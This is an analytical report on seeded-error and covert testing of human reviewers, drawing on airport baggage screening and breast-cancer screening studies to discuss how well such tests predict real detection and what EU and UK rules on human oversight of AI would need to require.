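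Baggage screening is also uniform enough for testers to reuse planted images. A picture of a gun can go into almost any bag, so a library of 1,000 images can serve every machine of the same type, and a gun looks much the same from one year to the next. When the system produces documents, a tester usually has to write and check each seeded error for a particular document, because a wrong dose, for example, makes sense only in the summary of a patient who takes that drug. The system's natural errors may also change whenever its developer releases a new version.

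Baggage screening is a visual task, so nearly everything the screener needs is on the screen. Nobody disputes whether the software inserted a gun. Someone reviewing an AI system's output often has to consult other material, such as patient notes, source documents or the rest of a program. Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error, as the two doctors did for a fifth of the sentences in AI-written arguments about surgery.

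Finally, a screener's decision about a planted image is easy to reverse. The software removes the image, the real bag is still at the machine, and a mistaken alarm about a real bag leads only to a second search. A seeded error in a medical record or a software release can reach other people and systems unless the tester withdraws it in time.

Some AI review resembles baggage screening. A person who approves an AI agent's commands with a keystroke makes many quick decisions, and software could insert a dangerous command and block it even if the person approves it. But whether a command is dangerous often depends on what the agent did earlier and what the user wanted. Deleting a folder may be what the user asked for or may destroy the only copy of their work.

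## Whether test scores predict detection in real work

A test can rank reviewers correctly and still misstate the percentage of errors they catch. Suppose three reviewers catch 90%, 80% and 70% of seeded errors, but only 60%, 50% and 40% of natural ones. A hospital could use the test to decide whom to retrain, because the order is the same, but not to estimate how many errors reach patients, because the test overstates detection by 30 percentage points. A test's average can also match the average in real work even though its ranking is useless.

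In Peltier and Becker's letter searches, the ranking of students partly carried over from frequent to rare targets, with a correlation of 0.67, but their average accuracy (hits minus false alarms) fell from 0.56 to 0.40. The two conditions differed only in how often targets appeared. A test and a job usually differ in many more ways, so performance on the two will probably be less strongly correlated.

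### Planted images and covert tests

Airports can compare planted-image scores with the results of covert tests, in which an auditor tries to get a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues did this for 1,184 covert tests at the European airport (their paper also gives the number as 1,194), all with the item hidden in cabin baggage. For each test, they calculated the screener's hit rate on planted images from the six months before the test and the six months after it.

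Screeners found 79% of the real items. When a screener's planted-image score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding a real item were 1.46 times as high, with a 95% interval of about 1.25 to 1.72. (The paper's text gives 1.48, which makes no practical difference.) With an average detection rate of 79%, this means a screener one standard deviation above the mean score would find about 85% of real items, and one a standard deviation below would find about 72%.

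Planted images helped to identify the better screeners, but hit rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats. They suggest that some planted images are unrealistically easy.

The covert-test average depends on how well the auditors hide the items, so it isn't a fixed measure of skill either. The airport's quality team graded each test for difficulty. The odds of finding an item in the hardest grade were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so screeners who found 90% of the easiest items would find only about 52% of the hardest. An airport could change its average by many points by changing the mix of easy and hard tests. The comparison between screeners is less vulnerable to this, because the researchers adjusted for difficulty, type of item, checkpoint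 and X-ray machine.

The study has two weaknesses. The quality team reassessed the difficulty after each test, when it could have known the result, and a missed item may look harder in hindsight. The planted-image scores also included images that screeners saw after the covert test, when staff had already discussed the result with them. The study therefore shows that the two scores are correlated, but it does not strictly test whether past planted-image scores predict later covert test results.

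### Why the correlation between screeners is weak

An earlier study, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe's *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (2018), was less encouraging. It examined whether a modified mobile app could predict how well professional screeners do their job, and also compared planted-image scores with covert test results. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, and concluded that the validity of planted-image scores was unclear.

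The two studies may agree more than they seem to. At the European airport, each screener faced an average of 2.5 covert tests, so few that chance alone gives a screener's pass rate a standard error of about 26 percentage points. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher predicts a pass rate 6 or 7 points higher. Buser and colleagues' figures therefore imply a correlation of only about 0.24 between a screener's planted-image score and covert-test pass rate. They could detect the relationship because they pooled more than a thousand tests.

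A researcher would need about 130 screeners to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. The lack of a correlation in Mitroff and colleagues' second data set is weak evidence that planted images rank people wrongly, unless each screener in it faced many covert tests.

The same problem affects any comparison between a test and real work. In the usual model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the work measure)

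Suppose a seeded test has a reliability of 0.8, but the record of real work has a reliability of only 0.1 because real errors are rare. Even if people's true ability on the test correlated perfectly with their true ability in real work, the observed correlation between the two scores would be about 0.28.

### The 2015 tests at US checkpoints

In 2015, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security ran covert tests of airport checkpoints. Officers failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*.

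Peltier and Becker cite this figure as the miss rate of baggage screeners. But covert tests can also involve pat-downs and manual bag searches, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean someone overlooked an item on an X-ray. The figure also isn't an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed, because the testers chose the items and hiding places and may have known the procedures better than most attackers.

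The result is a serious warning about how checkpoints performed against those tactics. It doesn't show whether planted images rank officers correctly, because that would require both scores for the same officers. It also doesn't show that American officers were worse than those at the European airport, who missed 21% of items, because a different team designed the tests there.

Live Science mentions one possible cause of missed threats that planted images may not capture. In "satisfaction of search", people who have found one target become less likely to find another in the same image. A screener who spots an oversized bottle of shampoo might then overlook a knife beside it. If the software mostly adds single threats to bags with nothing else wrong, scores on planted images will be a poor guide to how often screeners miss a second item.

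### Known cancers in ordinary screening

Breast screening allows a more direct comparison of miss rates, because researchers can put the same cases into both real work and a test. When Evans and colleagues did this with 50 cancers, radiologists missed 30% in the clinic but only 12% in the laboratory.

Fourteen radiologists shared the 100 planted cases in the clinic, 50 with cancer and 50 normal. Each saw about eight, far too few to rank individuals, so the researchers treated the whole practice as one observer. The planted cases had invented names and birthdays and raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising one. The system revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in about three hours.

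The practice had missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory session, all six radiologists found seven of these, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, at least to someone looking at a set with many cancers in it.

The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the session (27% of normal cases) than in the clinic (20%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a lower criterion. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.37 in the clinic and about 1.79 in the session. At the clinic's d′, raising false alarms from 20% to 27% would increase detection from 70% to only about 77%, less than the 88% seen in the session.

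The remaining 11 points could be due to chance, since the clinic results rest on 50 cases of each kind, or something other than prevalence may have helped, such as fewer distractions. Evans and colleagues consider motivation an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of all misses in screening. That estimate assumes that prevalence explains the whole difference in miss rates between the clinic and the laboratory, and that the planted cancers resembled natural ones. The 30% miss rate falls within the 20% to 30% that other researchers estimate for screening in general, but it depended on which cancers the researchers picked. Some came from mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal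 a year or two before screening found the cancer.

### When people do better in real work

David Gur and his colleagues' results seem to contradict these. In one experiment, 14 radiologists read sets of chest images with five levels of prevalence. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that prevalence had no effect on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a reader's ratings separate abnormal images from normal ones across all possible cut-offs. This area doesn't change if a reader merely becomes more reluctant to report an abnormality, so the result is compatible with a higher miss rate at low prevalence.

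Gur's group later analysed the confidence ratings from that experiment and found that they did change with prevalence. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, radiologists were more confident that the abnormality was present when prevalence was low. If they had acted on those ratings, they would have missed fewer abnormalities, whereas the usual low-prevalence effect is to miss more. The result is closer to the way people sometimes widen their idea of a target when it becomes rare.

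A third study, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and the laboratory. In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they made significantly better decisions in the clinic. They also differed less from one another there, so a laboratory test could make a competent reader look unusually weak.

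Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. How researchers choose cases can matter as much. Many cancers are known because a radiologist caught them at screening, so a set of cancers from clinical records can easily overstate how well radiologists detect cancer in the clinic.

Selection can also work the other way, as it did in Soh and colleagues' own study. The study gave ten Australian readers 200 of their own past cases each. A full set included ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed but colleagues had found. The reader's clinical detection rate on such a set was therefore 50%, whatever it had been in ordinary work. Some of the ten misses were probably bad luck, so the reader would be likely to score higher on a second reading even if nothing about the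 reader had changed. Five other readers who tried one of these sets caught a median of 70% of the cancers.

The ten readers tended to detect more cancers on the test than in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues mention that national standards limit how many women a reader may recall in the clinic, which could make readers stricter there. But if readers had been more lenient on the test, they should also have raised more false alarms on it, and they didn't.

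The study also measured how closely each reader's decisions on the test matched the original decisions in the clinic. Kendall's coefficient of concordance was between 0.69 and 0.73, equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.38 to 0.46. For two readings, the coefficient is 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely. The five other readers, who read the same images twice under identical conditions, reached only 0.77, or a correlation of 0.54. Much of the disagreement between the clinic and the test was therefore inconsistency that would have appeared even under identical conditions. Agreement was lowest when readers could not see a woman's previous mammograms, which suggests that a test should supply the same background material as the job.

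### Test sets and screening records

Miglioretti and colleagues compared each radiologist's test scores with their record on all ordinary screening mammograms, rather than on cases chosen by their clinical result. The 83 American radiologists read test sets of about 110 mammograms, of which 15 or 30 showed cancer.

The radiologists detected an average of 69% on the test and 87% in the clinic. The test understated detection by 18 points, while Evans and colleagues' laboratory session overstated it by 18. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the test figure also counts harmless findings that experts thought worth investigating. But the test score was probably lower mainly because the test cases were hard. When Miglioretti and colleagues looked up how radiologists had originally read the same mammograms in the clinic, detection of the cancers was about the same, at 73% to 83%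 in the clinic and 72% to 83% on the test.

People's ranking on the test also predicted their ranking in the clinic poorly. The correlation between detection on the test and in the clinic was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.36. It was 0.46 for the test sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, and close to zero for those with 30. Harder sets should rank people better because fewer people score near the maximum. Miglioretti and colleagues find it less clear why fewer cancers would help, and a set with fewer cancers should normally be less reliable. The 0.46 comes from 36 results and is one of several subgroup correlations, so it may be partly due to chance.

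The clinical records were also unreliable, because radiologists in the main comparison had read an average of only 26 cancers each in three years. With that many cancers, a detection rate near 87% has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points. On a test with 30 cancers, the standard error is about 8 points. If radiologists' true detection rates had a standard deviation of 5 points both on the test and in clinical work, and the two were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would still be only about 0.31.

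A larger British study found a clearer relationship. Readers in England's breast screening programme regularly take a test called PERFORMS, and two readers check each mammogram. In *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, Chen, James and colleagues (2021) counted the cancers that each of 536 readers missed as first reader but the second reader caught. This count had a correlation of 0.23 with the number of cancers the reader missed on the test, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with so many readers. Test scores therefore account for about 5% of the variation in the count, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the test "accurately reflects" real performance. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and the count leaves out any cancer that both readers missed.

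A manager might use the test to choose the lower-scoring half of the staff for retraining. The last column of the table shows what share of those people would also be in the lower half at work, given each correlation *r*. If the test were useless, the share would be 50%. The column assumes that both scores follow normal curves, which makes the share ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Study | Test score compared with | Correlation | Share of the test's lower half also in the lower half at work |
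|---|---|---|---|
| Peltier and Becker | Search with rarer targets | 0.67 | 73% |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, fewer and harder cancers | Screening records | 0.46 | 65% |
| Mitroff and colleagues, first data set | Covert tests | 0.31 | 60% |
| Buser and colleagues, implied by their model | Covert tests | 0.24 | 58% |
| Chen and colleagues | Cancers a second reader caught | 0.23 | 57% |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, all test sets | Screening records | 0.15 | 55% |

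The last column compares test scores with observed results at work, which depend partly on luck, so the share who truly belong in the lower half may be higher than the column shows. Even so, these correlations are a better reason to look more closely at someone's work than to dismiss that person.

A test may also predict who will improve. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compared 41 readers' test scores with the change in the number of cancers they found in real screening around the year of their first test. Readers who detected more cancers on the test improved more, with a correlation of 0.69, and so did those who raised more false alarms. This may be because readers who flag cases readily on a test begin to recall more women in the clinic too. Readers who improved more didn't necessarily find more cancers than their colleagues.

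### Why the percentages differ

A test can overstate or understate detection because it differs from ordinary work in several ways at once.

| How the test differs from ordinary work | Usual effect on the measured detection rate |
|---|---|
| Errors are more common | Raises it |
| Reviewers know they are being tested | Usually raises it |
| Reviewers have more time | Raises it |
| Reviewers get feedback | Raises it, if they learn that errors are common or what seeds look like |
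| Mistakes have no consequences | Unclear: people may take less care, but also have less reason to avoid false alarms |
| Seeds are easier to spot than natural errors | Raises it |
| Cases are harder than usual | Lowers it |
| Reviewers lack their usual tools or background material | Lowers it |

Planting errors in live work removes several of the differences between tests and real work, because reviewers keep their normal tools, deadlines and responsibilities. If planted errors are rare, the largest remaining uncertainty is whether they are as hard to spot as natural ones.

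Planted errors may differ from real ones in kind as well as difficulty. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans, and only four radiologists reported it. A test that planted only nodules could not have predicted this, however realistic the nodules were. Similarly, a reviewer who is good at finding wrong doses may overlook a summary that describes the wrong patient.

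### Observing natural errors

A covert test uses a real weapon in a real bag, but somebody still chose the weapon and where to hide it, so it is still a planted error, though a more realistic one. To find out how often reviewers catch natural errors, an organisation has to look for the ones they missed.

Waiting to see what happens can reveal errors that reviewers missed. Breast screening programmes, for example, count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a mammogram that seemed normal and before the next screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, puts these at about 15% to 40% of cancers in screened populations. Not all of them are reviewers' mistakes, since the tumour may have been invisible on the mammogram or may not have existed yet.

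Programmes can therefore re-examine the earlier images. ESR Essentials reports that 30% to 50% of the cancers found at screening were already visible on the previous mammogram. But a finding that is visible in hindsight isn't always one the reader should have acted on. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that such findings range from minor, benign-looking marks to obvious misses. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of the missed share from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that a cancer appeared later.

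Follow-up takes years in cancer screening. It would be faster for a hospital that checks AI-written summaries, but many errors might never be discovered. For example, if a summary omits a drug allergy, the omission causes no visible harm unless someone prescribes the drug.

An independent review can find missed errors whether or not they caused harm. Experts recheck a random sample of the summaries that the reviewer approved, without knowing what she decided. For the month with the 98% approval rate, the hospital reviewer's results on planted errors implied that she had passed about seven natural errors, or about 24 if she catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones.

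Rechecking 350 approved summaries from similar months would usually show which figure is closer. The experts should find two or three errors if her true detection rate is 60%, and eight or nine if it is 30%. Their chance of finding at least six is about 4% if her rate is 60% and about 86% if it is 30%. If they also checked the summaries she returned, they could count the natural errors she caught and estimate her detection rate without using the seeds.

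Experts miss errors too. If they find only half of the errors left in the sample, the hospital will underestimate how many the reviewer missed, so it might have two experts check each summary separately. It should also mix in some of the summaries she returned, so that the experts can't guess her decision. The sample has to be random, because a sample of only the summaries that somebody complained about wouldn't represent her usual work.

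Incident records are cheaper because most organisations already keep them, and they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Like other counts of errors found later, they are a poor basis for a detection rate. A hospital that encourages staff to report problems may record more missed errors than one that punishes staff for reporting, even if its reviewers catch more errors. The records are more useful for choosing new errors to plant. If an incident reveals that a reviewer approved a summary with another patient's test results, the hospital can plant similar errors and see whether other reviewers catch them.

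## What rules on human oversight require to be tested

Regulators of airports and nuclear power plants already require some of the people who watch over dangerous systems to pass performance tests. Rules on human oversight of AI require organisations to appoint competent people, but don't specify what share of errors those people must catch.

### Fields where failing a test has consequences

Airport screening rules come closest to legally requiring overseers to pass a seeded-error test. According to Buser and colleagues, European countries can include planted threat images in their national aviation security plans, among other measures such as a quota of bags to search by hand. If a screener's hit rate on the images falls below a threshold, EU rules require additional training.

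Under a US federal regulation (49 CFR 1544.411), a screener who works for an airline and fails an operational test of a screening task may not perform that task again until they complete remedial training. Because the scores are noisy, it matters that an unlucky screener loses some working hours rather than a job.

US reactor operators face a broader test, which covers whether they take the right action as well as whether they notice the problem. Under 10 CFR 55.59, every licensed operator must pass an operating test each year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years. Operators also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. If an operator doesn't meet the requirements, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may require additional training, and proof of its completion, before they return to licensed duties. Unlike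 screeners who see planted images, operators know when the test takes place.

Other rules require a set amount of practice instead of a test of performance. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings within 90 days. A regulator that tracks only these amounts can miss a decline in skill. Gan and Gan recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who rely on automation can still fly well without it.

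### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

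Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants, the vendor must make it possible for a loan officer to question and reverse a score. The bank must choose an officer who is qualified to do this and give them the authority to do it.

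Neither article sets a detection rate or requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Article 15, by contrast, requires providers to state how accurate the system itself is.

A regulator could argue that overseers who miss most errors are not overseeing "effectively", but it would need evidence of the misses, and the provider could reply that the system's design made good oversight possible. Article 9 offers a firmer basis for testing, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. A provider that relies on human review to reduce a risk could make the reviewers' detection rate one of those metrics, though the Act doesn't oblige it to.

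People who are aware of automation bias may still not be able to resist it. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even among experts.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before most would have taken effect on 2 August 2026. Systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. AI in products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028.

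The same law weakened the more general duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications, which providers can use to show that they comply.

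The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows that the clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room to specify error classes, sample sizes and pass marks.

The standard is also mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British notice of the draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*. A vendor could therefore show that its interface helps people notice errors in tests, even if loan officers at a bank using the system miss errors because they have too many cases.

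Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure for delayed AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, the standards bodies skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure here, they will not deal with any request for a minimum detection rate until the next version.

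In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding *Human oversight guideline*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects future compliance tests to range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and that the staff took a course, but needs an experiment, such as a seeded-error test, to find out whether the staff notice when something is wrong.

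### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Under UK data protection law, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone is "solely automated" if no human is meaningfully involved. An organisation that makes such decisions must inform the people affected and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A bank whose staff approve an AI system's loan decisions avoids these duties only if the staff's involvement is meaningful.

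The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what that means. One chapter of its draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says reviewers should have the authority to change a decision before it takes effect, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. They have to do this for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

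None of these criteria concerns results. A loan officer could meet all of them and still miss most of the wrong refusals.

The ICO's earlier AI guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, comes closer to calling for evidence. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A seeded-error test could provide that evidence, although the guidance doesn't mention one.

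The ICO's audit toolkit suggests a similar test but doesn't require it. Among its "options to consider", ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. Confusingly, it says to provide this information "if the human disagrees with the AI", when it would make more sense to provide it first and see whether the reviewer objects. The toolkit doesn't say how many times to run the exercise or what result would be good enough. It does expect organisations to have a test plan with a sample size and target accuracy rates, but these targets appear to apply to the AI system rather than the reviewer.

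Organisations' own accounts of their oversight are a poor substitute for such a test. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight. But according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, when the ICO looked at recruitment tools with more than 30 employers, it often found no meaningful human involvement. Many of the employers had described the tools as decision support. The two results are not directly comparable, because the survey covered AI use in general and the ICO looked only at hiring.

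The draft guidance was not yet final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's publication plan lists the final version for "Winter 2026". ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on the subject, in which it could ask for tests of reviewers.

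### Making evidence a condition

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, and they allow agencies and vendors to shift responsibility to the frontline staff who use it.

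Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review its case. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which could no longer count a reviewer as a safeguard merely because it had appointed one.

Evidence from published experiments might satisfy Green's condition before an algorithm goes into use. Gan and Gan recommend that an organisation keep measuring how well its own staff detect errors, because a detection requirement has to cover both their current ability and whether it will last. In their model, an organisation can meet such a requirement at first and fail it a few years later without changing its written policy.

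Seeded-error tests can supply only part of the evidence Green wants. They work where experts agree on what counts as an error, as with a benefit decision based on the wrong income. They are less useful when an official must judge whether someone's circumstances justify an exception, or when the objection is to using an algorithm for that decision at all.

### What a testing rule would have to specify

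A rule that only told organisations to "test human oversight" would let them choose easy errors and a low pass mark. The table lists the main points a regulator would have to settle, with example choices for a bank's loan reviewers.

| Point to settle | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Error classes | Wrong income, missing debts, refusals that contradict the bank's lending policy |
| Minimum detection rate | 80% for each class |
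| Confidence | 95% confidence that the true rate is above the minimum |
| False-alarm limit | Reviewers reject at most 5% of correct decisions |
| Frequency | Every year, and after any major change to the AI system |
| Who plants the errors | An independent tester, using cases the bank has not seen |
| Consequence of failure | Retraining and a new test; until the reviewers pass, the bank can't count their review as a safeguard |

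The minimum detection rate should depend on how often the AI system is wrong. If it makes the wrong decision on 2% of 10,000 applications, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 40 through. If it is wrong on 10%, the same reviewers let 200 through, and they would have to catch 96% to let only 40 through. A regulator that sets one detection rate for every system would therefore accept much more harm from the least accurate systems.

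The confidence requirement determines who bears the risk of an inconclusive test. Suppose the minimum is 80% and a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. The 95% interval for the true catch rate is 68% to 99%, so the reviewer fails if the bank has to prove that the rate is above 80%. If the regulator has to prove that it is below 80%, a reviewer who catches only 14 of 20 passes, because the interval of 46% to 88% still includes 80%. Putting the burden on the bank gives it a reason to run a larger test.

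Without a limit on false alarms, reviewers could pass the test by rejecting any system output that seems slightly doubtful. In lending, they could end up approving loans that people can't repay, and delaying or refusing loans to people who can.

An independent tester should choose which errors to plant and keep the final selection secret, because both the vendor and the bank benefit from a good score. The vendor could supply examples to choose from, since it knows the most about the system's typical mistakes. The regulator could also approve the pool of cases, as the British government does with image libraries for airports.

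Under UK law, if a bank can't show that its reviewers catch errors, the regulator could treat its decisions as solely automated, and the bank would have to provide the safeguards that apply to such decisions. One safeguard is the right to human intervention. The bank could assign the same reviewers to provide it, so the people who handle those requests would need to be tested too.

### Objections to mandatory tests

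A pass mark gives organisations a reason to train reviewers only on the errors in the test. This training is useful for those errors, because someone who learns to compare an applicant's stated income with the bank statements will also catch natural errors of that kind. But the probe experiments suggest that people don't get better at finding targets that nobody plants. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing kinds of error at random from a long list and adding new ones from incident reports, but the test still can't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

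Small organisations would struggle to run enough tests. A clinic that produces 50 AI-written summaries a month and plants errors in 2% of them would need 29 months to plant the 29 errors that a 90% minimum requires, for one class alone. Vendors or professional bodies could share seeded cases between clinics, which would save most of the work of writing them, but reviewers would still have to spend time on each one. A regulator could also limit the duty to decisions that can do serious harm, or allow small organisations to pool their results. Pooled results would show how well reviewers do on average, but not whether a particular clinic's reviewer is good enough.

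The ICO's impact assessment reports that 1% of small UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024. A testing rule could affect a larger share of small firms, because it would apply to firms that say a person makes the final decision, and these figures leave many of them out.

Maintaining the skill may also cost money. In Gan and Gan's numerical model, staff must be able to catch at least half of the errors when the automated checker fails. For an organisation that bears the full cost of its errors, this requirement adds no cost if the checker is mediocre, because the organisation would have kept that much skill anyway. With the best checker, which gives the organisation the most reason to let human skill decline, the requirement raises its costs by about 15%.

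Workers may see the tests as surveillance. Two thirds of the radiologists who answered the survey on fictional patients were worried about disciplinary action. If the purpose is to find out whether the organisation's oversight works, the tester can report a result for the whole team and withhold individual scores from managers, unless there is only one reviewer. Organisations that follow the ICO's toolkit already monitor reviewers by logging every override of the AI and the reason for it. This log is arguably less fair to reviewers than the tests, because a manager can't tell from it whether the overrides were correct.

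A planted error that reviewers miss could also affect a real decision. Using invented cases and withdrawing them automatically will usually prevent this. If the decision takes effect immediately, or other systems copy the data at once, the tester should use a simulator, as reactor operators do to practise responding to a loss of coolant. The drawback is that the reviewers will know it is a test.

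The hardest objection is that a certificate could make people trust a system that still does harm. Green's criticism of human oversight applies here, because an agency could cite its reviewers' good scores to defend an algorithm it should not be using. Reviewers can also catch a much larger share of errors in tests than in real work. Supporters of testing can reply that the law already gives organisations credit for human review without any score, so a test with published limits would at least replace an assumption with some evidence. To keep that evidence from being overstated, the certificate should name the error classes tested, and the regulator should require independent experts to recheck a random sample of the decisions reviewers approved.
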